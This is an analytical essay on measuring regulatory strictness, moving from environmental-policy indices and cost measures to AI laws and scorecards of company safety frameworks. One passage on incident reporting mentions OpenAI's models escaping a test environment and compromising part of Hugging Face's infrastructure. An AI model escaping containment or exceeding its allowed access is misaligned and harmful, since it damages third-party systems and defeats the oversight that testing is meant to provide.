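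The OECD left out policies that it could not compare in this way. It excluded voluntary agreements because they vary from site to site and their stringency is difficult to assess. An AI index that followed the same rule would include reporting deadlines and fines but leave out almost everything in a company's safety framework.

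## Measuring strictness by cost or by results

An index built from the text of rules depends on the choice of rules, scale and weights. Many economists avoid these choices by ignoring the text and measuring how much firms spend to comply, or how much pollution remains. Each country then gets a number with a natural unit, which also reflects things the OECD index leaves out, such as voluntary agreements and lax inspections.

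In *Measuring environmental regulatory stringency*, Brunel and Levinson identified four conceptual problems with measuring strictness, which they argued are deeper than the shortage of data that researchers often cite.

Multidimensionality means that governments regulate many things with many tools. A country can be strict about sulphur from power stations and lax about farm waste in rivers, so no single rule shows how strict it is overall. Some researchers have nevertheless used the amount of lead allowed in petrol as a stand-in for all environmental policy.

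Simultaneity means that strictness and its supposed effects influence each other. *An Industry-Adjusted Index of State Environmental Compliance Costs* (Levinson, 2001) gives the example of Los Angeles, which had both the dirtiest air and the toughest emission standards in the United States. Someone who knew only those two facts might wrongly conclude that tough standards cause smog.

Industrial composition is the mix of industries in a place. Businesses in a state with many oil refineries spend more on pollution control than businesses in a state with many furniture workshops, even under identical rules.

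Capital vintage is the age of equipment. Rules are often stricter for new equipment than for old, so two states with the same law can face different costs if their equipment differs in age. For example, US law requires costly sulphur dioxide controls on new boilers but not on existing ones. Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues (2025), in *Still Your Grandfather’s Boiler*, estimate that this difference helped keep old boilers running by lowering an exempt boiler's chance of being retired in a given year by 2.4 percentage points.

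In *Measuring the Stringency of Environmental Regulations*, Brunel and Levinson (2016) reviewed the existing approaches and found that few came close to the ideal of a single practical measure with a sound basis in theory.

### Compliance spending

For about two decades, until 1994, the US Census Bureau asked manufacturers what they spent on controlling pollution. Economists usually divided each state's total by the size of its economy or workforce and used the result to measure strictness. Levinson objected that this method mostly identifies states with polluting industries, and he proposed a correction.

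Let P be what a state's manufacturers spend on pollution control in a year, and Y their output. The uncorrected measure is

S = P / Y

Levinson then predicts what the state would spend if each of its industries spent at the national average rate for that industry:

Ŝ = sum over industries of (industry's share of the state's output × industry's national spending per dollar of output)

The corrected index is the ratio of the two:

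S* = S / Ŝ

A value above 1 means that the state's manufacturers spend more than the same industries do elsewhere. Suppose paper mills nationwide spend 4 cents per dollar of output, electronics factories spend half a cent, and two states have only these industries.

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Paper's share of output | 80% | 10% |
| Electronics' share of output | 20% | 90% |
| Predicted spending per dollar | 3.3 cents | 0.85 cents |
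| Actual spending per dollar | 3.0 cents | 1.1 cents |
| Corrected index | 0.91 | 1.29 |

Manufacturers in A spend almost three times as much per dollar as those in B, but B comes out as stricter.

With the correction, New Jersey falls from 20th to 34th of 48 states because it has a lot of polluting industry, and Oregon rises from 24th to 12th. The gaps between states also shrink by almost half, so much of the apparent difference in strictness came from the mix of industries.

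The correction misses differences within each industry category. Levinson's data put pulp mills, which pollute heavily, in the same category as factories that assemble envelopes. Costs also vary for reasons unrelated to the law, such as the wages of environmental engineers. Small states' rankings can change sharply in a short time. Rhode Island, for example, went from 42nd in 1986 to 4th in 1988. Levinson thinks some of the year-to-year variation probably comes from sampling error or the small size of some states. He had also built an earlier index from confidential records of individual plants, with much finer categories. For 1988, its correlation with the corrected index is only 0.19, although both are supposed to measure the cost of complying with the same rules.

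Levinson's index also correlates negatively with five rankings published by environmental groups, with correlations from -0.19 to -0.37. Louisiana is 5th by corrected cost and 47th on the widely cited Green Index. California is 29th by cost and second on two of the groups' lists. This is partly because some of the groups gave states credit for clean air and water, while factories in dirty places have to spend more on cleaning up. The groups also counted things that cost manufacturers nothing, such as kerbside recycling and public parks. The two kinds of ranking measure different things, so they can differ without either being wrong.

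### Shadow prices and emissions

A spending survey records only the costs that a company recognises as pollution control. *Measuring Environmental Action and Economic Performance in Developing Countries* lists costs that are easier to overlook, including delays, redesigned products and lost output. Economists can try to use shadow prices to infer the full cost from how firms behave.

The shadow price of pollution is the most a firm would pay for permission to emit one more tonne. If C is the lowest cost of making a given amount of goods while emitting e tonnes, the shadow price is -dC/de, the rate at which that cost falls as emissions rise. An unregulated firm pollutes until further pollution saves it nothing, so its shadow price is zero. Under a tight limit, emitting one more tonne might save the firm $60, so the limit's strictness would be $60 per tonne.

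Economists often apply the method to polluting inputs such as fuel, which have a market price. *Shadow prices, environmental stringency and international competitiveness* (van Soest, List and Jeppesen, 2006) measures strictness as the input's shadow price minus its market price. If a firm pays $50 for a unit of fuel, and one more unit would save it $65 on labour and machinery (the shadow price), it would normally buy more. The $15 gap suggests that a rule is stopping it. The paper estimates such gaps for two industries in nine European countries.

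Hille (2017), in *Pollution havens*, covers 28 OECD countries but uses the shadow price of energy itself rather than the gap. Anything else that makes energy expensive, such as a tax meant only to raise revenue, can therefore look like strict climate policy. Von Graevenitz, Rottner and Richter (2023), in *Is Germany Becoming the European Pollution Haven?*, used data on output, trade and emissions to infer an implicit carbon price for Germany and the rest of the EU. All these estimates depend on a model of how firms minimise their costs or choose their emissions, and nobody can check them against a bill a firm has paid.

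Brunel and Levinson proposed a measure based on emissions instead. It corrects for the industry mix much as Levinson's index does, but with the ratio turned upside down, because low emissions are supposed to indicate strict policy:

index = predicted emissions per dollar of output / actual emissions per dollar of output

The prediction assumes that each of a country's industries emits at the international average rate for that industry. If a country is predicted to emit 300 grams of carbon dioxide per dollar and actually emits 200, its score is 1.5. Researchers can calculate a separate score for each pollutant. A law that nobody enforces does not raise the score.

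The weakness of this measure is that it counts anything that makes a country's production cleaner as strictness. When Galeotti and colleagues calculated the carbon dioxide version for 19 OECD countries, Sweden and France had the highest averages for 1995 to 2009. Both get much of their electricity from nuclear and hydroelectric plants, which they built largely for reasons other than climate policy.

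### How well the measures agree

Galeotti and colleagues ranked 19 countries by each of 13 measures. Their rank correlations compare only the order of the countries, so 1 means that two measures put the countries in the same order, and -1 means that they put them in reverse order.

| Measures compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| OECD index and a statistical model built on the same policy data | 0.85 |
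| Emissions measure for carbon dioxide and one for several pollutants | 0.69 |
| OECD index and firms' spending on pollution control | 0.35 |
| OECD index and the carbon dioxide measure | 0.28 |
| Firms' spending and the carbon dioxide measure | 0.21 |
| Firms' spending and public spending on energy research | 0.14 |
| Firms' spending and revenue from environmental taxes | -0.10 |

Measures of the same kind sometimes agree well, but the high figure at the top of the table is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because all seven composite indices in the comparison use the OECD's policy data. Measures of different kinds agree poorly. Denmark ranks first on the OECD index and 13th on the carbon dioxide measure, while France ranks 11th and second respectively. The table gives little support to Galeotti and colleagues' conclusion that composite indices agree best with emissions measures,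 since the OECD index agrees slightly better with firms' spending than with the carbon dioxide measure.

The choice of measure also changes what researchers conclude about the effects of strict policy. Galeotti and colleagues tested whether stricter countries produce a larger share of environmental patents. They found no significant link when they measured strictness by spending, public research or taxes. With most of the composite indices, they found a small positive link within the same year, which faded when they used the previous year's index. With the emissions measures, they found a link only when they used the previous year's figures.

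Galeotti and colleagues repeated the exercise for energy efficiency. By most composite indices, strict policy appeared to reduce the energy a country uses per dollar of GDP. But countries that collected more environmental tax relative to GDP appeared to use more energy, which the researchers found hard to explain. This may be because a country that burns more fuel collects more tax at any given tax rate.

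Conclusions about trade have changed too. The "pollution haven effect" is a rise in a country's net imports of dirty goods when its rules become stricter. According to Hille, early studies compared industries at a single point in time and generally found no such effect. Some found that industries with high pollution-control costs were leading exporters. Later studies, which followed the same industries over several years and corrected for simultaneity, found the effect more often. Hille's own study, which uses shadow prices, also finds it. Studies that measure strictness by the price of European carbon permits have mostly found no significant effect on trade.

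Even a single measure can support opposite conclusions. When Levinson compared states, those with a higher corrected index attracted more foreign investment in manufacturing. When he looked at changes within each state, the link disappeared for manufacturing as a whole and turned negative for chemicals, where a typical rise in a state's index went with about 6% less foreign investment. The second method is more credible because states differ in many ways that affect both their rules and their appeal to investors.

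### The same obstacles in AI

AI policy is clearly multidimensional, and the other three obstacles also have counterparts in it.

Simultaneity may be a worse problem for AI than for pollution. Mondaq's *New era of compliance in the EU for large general-purpose AI models* reports that Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model to vetted partners to reduce the risk of misuse, particularly in cybercrime. The controls were tight because the model was dangerous, so in a comparison of developers, the strictest controls could go with the highest risk, even if every control worked. A developer with weak models might have loose rules and low risk. Environmental economists deal with this partly by following the same state or industry over time. That is harder with an AI company, because its models usually become more capable in the same months that it rewrites its rules.

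AI developers differ in what they release, much as states differ in their mix of industries. A company that runs its models only on its own servers can monitor users and block them. A company that publishes its models' weights can do neither once people have downloaded the weights. The two would have different safety costs under identical rules, just as refineries and furniture workshops do. A correction like Levinson's would compare each company's spending with the average for its type of release. Levinson had 48 states to average over, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, so for some types of release the average would be one company's own spending.

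Capital vintage affects compliance costs under the EU's AI Act. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the rules for general-purpose models applied to new models from August 2025. The Act gives models that were already on the market until August 2027, so a developer whose products are mostly older models has lower compliance costs for now. This probably matters less for AI than for boilers, because companies replace their main models within a year or two. Models with published weights are an exception, since people can keep using them indefinitely.

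AI also has no equivalent of an emissions record. Inspectors can measure the sulphur leaving a chimney, but nobody can observe the probability of a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Incident reports are the nearest substitute. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes how OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI told both the EU's AI Office and the public. The article adds that US state laws may be poorly suited to such events. If so, a count of official reports would make Europe look more dangerous than America partly because Europe's reporting rules are stricter.

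### What AI rules cost

The most widely repeated estimate is that the AI Act raises the cost of an AI system by up to 17%. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites it together with a figure of up to €400,000 per system, and *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) still uses it. The 17% estimate comes from a study published in 2021, when the Act was a proposal. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) gives a much lower estimate, between 0.07% and 1.34% of the total investment in a general-purpose model. That analysis also predates the final law, although it assumed the most demanding duties then under discussion. The Future Society used it to argue for stricter rules.

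Both estimates could be roughly right, because they concern different duties and different products. A percentage also depends on the size of the project. If compliance costs $2 million, it adds 20% to the cost of a $10 million project and 0.2% to that of a $1 billion one, so by this measure the same law is a hundred times stricter for the smaller project.

Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, asked three language models to estimate how many hours companies would need to comply with proposed rules. One was a US federal rule that would have required developers to report on their AI work. The government's estimate for the first year was 333 hours. ChatGPT's estimate was 280, Grok's 380 and Claude's 1,140, according to AEI's *Why New York's new AI legislation is problematic*, in which Rinehart later used a similar method for New York's RAISE Act. The highest of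 the three estimates is about four times the lowest, and ChatGPT's is below the official figure, although Rinehart thinks official figures are systematically too low.

All of these figures are forecasts. No survey like the Census Bureau's, in which companies reported what they had spent, exists for AI. Such a survey would also miss what may be the largest cost of a strict rule, the income a company loses by delaying a model. Anthropic's pause on releases in November 2026 may have cost it far more than its audits and reports do, but no rule required the pause, so its losses would not measure the strictness of any law.

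### How much risk safeguards remove

Forecasts are also the main way to put a number on the risk that safeguards remove. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reported a survey of 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 people with strong forecasting records. They estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert's answers were:

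| Scenario | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI lets half of non-experts make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

On these figures, safeguards remove about 90% of the risk that AI adds. Since each such epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, the reduction of 0.85 percentage points prevents at least 850 expected deaths a year. Measures like expected deaths prevented could be used to rank very different policies.

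However, the last row combines two safeguards. AI companies protect their models against users who try to get round their restrictions, and the law requires companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The figure doesn't separate their effects, so it doesn't show how much of the reduction is due to an AI law. If a country already screened DNA orders well, the same AI law might remove much less risk there.

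The forecasters' record is also mixed. Most expected AI not to match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report that forecasters in a second survey erred in the other direction. These forecasters predicted the results of an eight-week trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks relevant to making a virus. The median forecast was that 27% of novices with access to language models would complete the three main tasks. Only 5% did, compared with 7% of those who had only the internet, a difference that was not statistically significant. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it is better evidence about the forecasters than about what AI can do now.

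The same people disagreed widely about the risk of an outbreak in 2028. The middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. After they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts, the range narrowed and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

### Whether one unit would settle the ranking

A common unit makes it possible to rank any two laws or frameworks against each other. If one law prevents 850 expected deaths a year and another prevents 600, the first is stricter in the protection sense, even if the second has better audits. Nobody has to choose weights for audits and thresholds, because each counts for as much risk as it removes. A ranking by cost works the same way, with dollars in place of deaths.

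Cost is much easier to measure than results, but it is a poor guide to protection. Suppose a company develops a filter that blocks dangerous biology questions for a tenth of the previous price. A law that requires such filters now costs less to obey and protects people just as well, but it would score as weaker on an index based on cost. Levinson's results show that this problem also arises in practice, since the states where manufacturers spent the most tended to be those that environmental groups ranked lowest. A cost index can still be useful to an investor or a company choosing a location.

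Reducing risk is closer to what most people want from a safety law, but uncertainty about it can prevent a complete ordering. If law A is estimated to prevent between 100 and 900 deaths and law B between 300 and 700, the estimates don't show which prevents more. The two laws are unranked again, this time because too little is known about their effects, not because each is stricter on a different dimension.

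A single measure of risk would also have to combine different harms. Treating the 50 deaths and the $1 billion in the American state laws' definition of catastrophic risk as equally bad would value a death at $20 million. Parry and colleagues asked about outbreaks that cause at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, which would put the value at $10 million. Neither definition was meant to set an exchange rate, but an index that added deaths to financial damage would need one, and the choice of rate could change which of two laws ranked higher.

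The uncertainty is less of a problem for comparing laws than for estimating the risk. A forecaster who puts the risk of an outbreak at 0.005% and one who puts it at 1% could both think that law A would halve it and law B would cut it by a quarter. They would agree on the ranking even though their risk estimates differ by a factor of 200. A survey could test for such agreement by asking each forecaster how likely a catastrophe would be if every state copied New York's law, and how likely if every state copied California's.

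## How company safety frameworks are scored today

A survey of forecasters could cover company frameworks as well as laws. The groups that rate frameworks instead read the documents and score them, which is quicker. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records which elements each policy contains but doesn't score them.

In 2024, Alaga and colleagues proposed a rubric for GovAI with seven criteria, including robustness, and 21 indicators that explain them. An evaluator would grade a framework from A to F on each criterion, but Alaga and colleagues did not grade any companies. When Stelling and colleagues graded companies, they wrote much narrower criteria because they think ones as broad as robustness don't specify which practices would satisfy them.

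### SaferAI's 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues did their scoring at SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on AI risk management. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) covered the ratings that SaferAI released in July 2025, and the paper contains a later set. The criteria come from a model of risk management that Campos and colleagues had adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. There are 65 of them in four dimensions, each with a quarter of the total weight:

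- Risk identification covers whether a company lists the known risks, looks for unknown ones and works out how each could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept, and which measurements would show that a model had gone past that point.
- Risk treatment covers safeguards and monitoring.
- Risk governance covers who makes decisions, who checks them and what outsiders learn.

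A scorer gives each framework one of seven marks on each criterion.

| Mark | What the scorer found |
|---|---|
| 0% | No mention |
| 10% | A bare acknowledgement |
| 25% | Some information, few details |
| 50% | Decent information, important gaps |
| 75% | Substantial detail, minor gaps |
| 90% | Comprehensive detail |
| 100% | The highest possible standard |

The marks are closer together at the two ends because Stelling and colleagues think that telling silence from a brief mention takes more precision than telling apart two middling answers. That is a reason for having more levels there, but averaging the marks also treats them as a cardinal scale, on which the size of each gap matters. If criteria are equally weighted, raising two of them from 25% to 50% adds as much to the total as raising five from 0% to 10%.

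In the Future of Life Institute's (2025) score sheet for the same criteria, risk identification has 25% of the total weight, and classifying known risks has 40% of that. Half of the classification score depends on whether the company covers the risks in the published literature, and half on whether it justifies the ones it leaves out. Each half therefore has 5% of the total weight (25% × 40% × 50%). Anthropic got 50% on the first half and 10% on the second, which makes 30% for classification.

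Firm promises such as "we will" score higher than loose ones such as "we may consider". On some criteria, a company can get full marks in either of two ways. For example, it can evaluate its models robustly itself or have an outside group do so.

One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance. Two more checked all the marks for consistency. SaferAI published the mark for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, along with the passages it was based on, the reasoning and a suggested improvement.

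| Company | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
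| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best practice combined | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The last row shows an imaginary company with the best mark that any of the twelve achieved on each criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median. Stelling and colleagues conclude that companies could do much better by copying one another. The gap is widest in governance, possibly because companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, while methods for analysing the risks of frontier AI are still being developed. Each promise counted in the 54% was made by at least one company, but a single company might not be able to keep them all.

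No company got more than 10% for looking for unknown kinds of risk, and none reached 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. The median mark for having a senior executive in charge of risk was 0%, though Anthropic got 75%. These marks measure frameworks against an ideal that Stelling and colleagues call aspirational, so Anthropic's score of 34% doesn't mean that it has a third of the safeguards it needs.

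The table covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy because SaferAI's assessment closed before version 3.0 appeared in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute notes that SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so these scores describe an earlier set of frameworks.

### The AI Safety Index and AI Lab Watch

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* covers much more than frameworks. Its Summer 2026 edition rates nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The indicators include results on safety benchmarks, lobbying on AI laws, and work for armed forces. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* points out that the panel was judging changes in company policy on military work, and that military use alone is not evidence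 that a model is unsafe.

The Institute's staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a survey, which five of the nine answered. Seven experts in AI research and governance then reviewed the evidence, each in the domains closest to their expertise. A reviewer gives each company one letter grade per domain and decides how much each indicator within it matters. The Institute averages the reviewers' grades to get a domain score, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score, so safety frameworks make up a sixth of the total.

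The table below adds the safety-framework grades from the Future of Life Institute's previous edition, published in December 2025.

| Company | Overall, Summer 2026 | Safety frameworks, Winter 2025 | Safety frameworks, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | D- | D- |
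| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | F | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D+ | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | Not included | F |

Letter grades can make small changes look large. OpenAI's overall grade dropped from C+ to C between the two editions, but its score fell only from 2.31 to 2.28, crossing the C+ boundary of 2.3. The second edition also had one more panel member and two more indicators, and either change could account for the 0.03 difference.

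Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B- between the two editions, even though its revised policy, released in the interim, weakened its pause commitment. The reviewers disliked that change to what was evidently the promise they cared about most, and one wrote that the company's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". But the panel also judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed of the five that companies had published, and credited its definitions, threat modelling and outside reviews. The panel's evidence included a second Anthropic document, written to comply with the law.

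Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no published framework, but reviewers gave each a D-, with some credit for having safety teams and signing general commitments. SaferAI scored only companies that had published a framework, so its table omits Mistral, which promised one at Seoul but had not produced it. Cohere, which made the same promise and kept it, comes last in the table.

AI Lab Watch was a website run by one person. Stein-Perlman (2025) listed actions that AI companies could take to prevent an existential catastrophe and used public information to score seven companies on them. For planning, Google DeepMind got 26%, Anthropic 14%, and OpenAI and Meta 0%. For sharing information about risks, Anthropic got 35%, OpenAI 32%, Google DeepMind 13% and Meta 0%. Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025.

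Stein-Perlman had doubts about his own percentages. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, which announced the site's redesign, he wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and mostly regarded the scorecard as a collection of information. When a reader asked why it then had so many numbers, he replied that they were much better than nothing and better than any existing substitute. Another commenter called the scores guesswork and asked what 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. SaferAI can explain a score on a single criterion because it describes each of its seven marks, but it has no such description for an overall score of 34%, which averages many marks on unrelated matters.

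### Why Meta and Google DeepMind change places

SaferAI and the Institute's panel both assessed the frameworks of five companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The two assessors agree on the order of nine of the ten possible pairs and disagree only about Google DeepMind and Meta.

| Rating | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| SaferAI, overall | 20% | 21% |
| AI Lab Watch, overall | 20% | 5% |
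| AI Safety Index, safety frameworks, Winter 2025 | C+ | D+ |
| AI Safety Index, safety frameworks, Summer 2026 | C | C- |
| AI Safety Index, overall, Summer 2026 | C | D+ |

Stelling and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in scope. They scored only what companies commit to in their frameworks, while the other two projects also considered material such as safety research and model cards, which report a model's test results. They therefore see the ratings as complementary. Stelling and colleagues found that Meta described how its models could cause harm more explicitly than Google DeepMind did, and made more detailed promises about monitoring models after release. Google DeepMind relied more on phrases like "may be updated if deemed necessary".

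This probably explains most of the gap with AI Lab Watch, where Meta scored zero on planning and on sharing information about risks. It is a weaker explanation for the Future of Life Institute's safety-framework grades, because the Institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on evidence that SaferAI supplied, though its own panel did the grading. The panel also saw other material, including the companies' survey answers, so scope may still explain part of the difference.

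SaferAI and the panel also read different versions of the frameworks, which seems to make their disagreement look smaller than it is. In December 2025, the panel put Google DeepMind a full grade ahead of Meta. By June 2026, the panel had Google DeepMind's version 3.1 and Meta's new Advanced AI Scaling Framework, both from April, after SaferAI's assessment had closed, and Google DeepMind's lead had shrunk to a third of a grade. The two ratings were further apart when the texts were closer in date, so the newer versions don't seem to explain the disagreement.

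The date of assessment matters more for xAI. It scored 5% for risk identification in the Future of Life Institute's score sheet of July 2025 and 22% in SaferAI's paper. Between the two assessments, xAI replaced its draft framework with a final version.

Scorers can also change their minds about the same text. OpenAI last updated its framework in April 2025. The July score sheet gives the company 30% for classifying known risks, and SaferAI's later paper gives it 63%. Its overall mark for risk identification rose only from 27% to 32%, so if the weights stayed the same, its other marks in that dimension must have fallen. Unless the July sheet used an older version of OpenAI's framework, the same document was scored quite differently the second time. Stelling and colleagues say they kept their method fixed, but that when one company revised its framework, they also rechecked the other companies'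 marks for consistency. A company's score can therefore change because a competitor revised its framework.

Small changes of this kind are enough to reverse the order of Meta and Google DeepMind. Their averages before rounding are about 21.25% and 20.5%, a gap of 0.75 points. If a scorer gave Google DeepMind 50% instead of 25% on one criterion with 5% of the total weight, its overall score would rise by 1.25 points and it would pass Meta. Anthropic leads OpenAI by only one point, so their order is nearly as easy to reverse.

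Differences in weighting may also have contributed. Meta leads on three of SaferAI's four dimensions, but Google DeepMind is seven points ahead on risk treatment, so a reader who cares mostly about safeguards could rank it first using SaferAI's own marks. The Institute's reviewers were free to give safeguards that much weight. They praised Google DeepMind for linking its thresholds to recognised levels of security, which is part of risk treatment, and faulted Meta on chemical and biological risks, for which it disclosed no specific performance thresholds. These comments could mean that the reviewers gave more weight to safeguards and the worst dangers, or that they marked the same indicators differently.

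People outside the panel can't tell why its grades differ from SaferAI's, because each reviewer records one grade for the whole domain rather than one for each indicator, and the Institute keeps individual grades confidential. The Institute acknowledges a tension between letting experts weigh the indicators as they think best and keeping them consistent with one another. Its reviewers and SaferAI's could settle the question by scoring the same versions of the two frameworks, criterion by criterion, before applying weights. Any remaining differences would then be due to the scorers.

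### What the scores reward

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assess whether a company describes a process, not whether the process is any good. A company can earn credit for defining a capability threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model before release. It can also earn credit for promising outside audits and then choose auditors who lack expertise or independence. They say that judging quality would require internal documents and data on how well safeguards work, which outsiders don't have.

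The marks measure specificity as well as strictness, because most of the seven levels refer to how much detail a company gives. This may have helped xAI, which gets 21% for risk analysis and evaluation, the same as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but 5% for risk treatment. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI set numerical limits for two kinds of risk but did not explain which safeguards would follow if a model exceeded them. The Institute's reviewers noted that nobody at xAI has defined authority over such decisions, and called its thresholds "effectively non-binding".

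Penalising loose language partly corrects for this, since a phrase like "may consider" forbids nothing. But a company that promised little could still score well if its wording was firm and precise.

A framework is also only a statement of what a company intends. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card. Stelling and colleagues add that xAI's draft framework set specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded in cyber evaluations. The final version, published the month after the release, left those thresholds out. A scorer who reads only that version would not learn that the thresholds had existed or that Grok 4 had exceeded them.

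The Institute's panel found similar gaps when it looked beyond the frameworks. It thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable as written, but that the company had undermined it by enforcing an agreement that forbids criticism. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use, so the tests could not have prevented harm during that period.

Companies can also do more than they promise. Anthropic published research in 2022 that described open-ended searches for unknown risks, but its framework does not commit the company to them. SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, drew on all public documents and could have counted such research. Stelling and colleagues dropped that approach because a research paper may describe an experiment that the company has since abandoned, large companies publish more than small ones, and model cards vary too much to compare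 fairly, even within one company.

They concede that this method may underrate companies that have good practices but sparse documents, and overrate companies that write good documents but don't follow them. They argue that the criteria cover practices companies ought to state publicly, so a low score is fair as a judgment of the framework even if it is unfair to the company. That is a good answer for readers who want to know what a company has committed itself to, but it is less helpful for those who want to know which company is safer.

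Most of the evidence for the Institute's broader approach also comes from the companies. The Institute says that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and has to assume that official reports are true. It leaves out some important matters, such as spending on protecting model weights, because companies rarely disclose them.

All the raters depend on judgment. Stelling and colleagues accept that reasonable people could disagree about whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%, and say they discussed their scores until few disagreements remained. Agreement reached through discussion doesn't show that another team would have given the same scores.

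SaferAI also helped to write one of the frameworks it rates. The framework belongs to G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, and came third overall and second on governance. Stelling and colleagues disclose SaferAI's involvement in their paper. The high score need not reflect favouritism. SaferAI has firm views on what frameworks should contain, so a framework written with its advice would probably do well on its criteria even with an impartial scorer. Readers can check the quotations and reasoning behind each of G42's marks and substitute their own, which they can't do for a grade in the *AI Safety Index*.

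## What can be ranked without weights

A reader who rejects SaferAI's weights can still use its scores. Anthropic dominates G42, meaning it scores higher on all four dimensions. Dominance is the least disputed basis for a ranking because no one has to decide how much an audit matters compared with a threshold.

### The rule

Suppose A and B have scores a₁ to aₙ and b₁ to bₙ on n dimensions, with higher scores being stricter. A dominates B if

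aᵢ ≥ bᵢ for every dimension i, and aᵢ > bᵢ for at least one.

Suppose two frameworks or laws, A and B, score aᵢ and bᵢ on dimension i, which has weight wᵢ. The gap between their weighted averages is the sum of wᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ). If A dominates B, meaning it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one, this sum is positive under any positive weights, so A comes first. If each scores higher on some dimension, giving nearly all the weight to a dimension on which one leads puts that one first. Dominance therefore ranks a pair exactly when every set of positive weights puts the same one first.

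Dominance also needs only ordinal scales, because renumbering the levels without changing their order can't change which policy dominates which.

Dominance gives a partial ordering. Nothing dominates itself, two items can't dominate each other, and if A dominates B and B dominates C, then A dominates C. The technical term for a pair that dominance leaves unranked is "incomparable", which is too strong here because a reader who has weights can still compare the two.

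Ranking without weights still assumes that people agree on the list of dimensions and agree that a higher score on each is stricter. The second assumption is fairly safe if stringency means what a policy requires, but less safe if it means how well the policy protects people. Karnofsky thought that the prospect of a pause put pressure on Anthropic's risk assessments. If he is right, adding a pause commitment to a policy could produce one that dominates the original but protects people less.

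The economist Amartya Sen defended incomplete rankings of this kind in *On Economic Inequality* (1973). Different measures of inequality often rank the same two income distributions in opposite orders. Sen proposed ranking a pair only when every measure in a chosen set gives the same order.

### Reading a Hasse diagram

A Hasse diagram, named after the German mathematician Helmut Hasse, shows a partial ordering as a chart. Each item goes above everything it dominates, and a line joins two items if the upper one dominates the lower one and nothing comes between them. This is the diagram for six of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues scored:

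```
    Anthropic           OpenAI
     |      \          /     |
     |       \        /      |
    G42    Google DeepMind  Meta
      \           |         /
         \        |      /
            \     |   /
                Magic
```

A company dominates every company that can be reached from it by following the lines downwards. Anthropic, for example, dominates Magic through both G42 and Google DeepMind. A direct line between Anthropic and Magic would be redundant, which is why, as *Partial Orders in Applied Sciences* (2011) points out, a Hasse diagram never contains a triangle. Height on the page indicates a ranking only between companies connected by a downward path. No such path leads from Anthropic to Meta, so dominance doesn't rank those two, although Meta is drawn lower.

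Brüggemann and Patil's textbook on ranking with several indicators starts from the European Union's list of chemicals on the market. The list had 100,000 entries, and regulators had to decide which to test first. A diagram like this one can help with such a decision without ranking everything, because it shows which items have nothing above them.

### The twelve frameworks

Twelve companies make 66 pairs, and dominance on SaferAI's four dimension scores ranks 33 of those pairs. If the scores on different dimensions were unrelated, one company would lead the other on all four in only about one pair in eight, or about eight pairs. The actual figure is about four times as high because companies that do well on one dimension tend to do well on the others.

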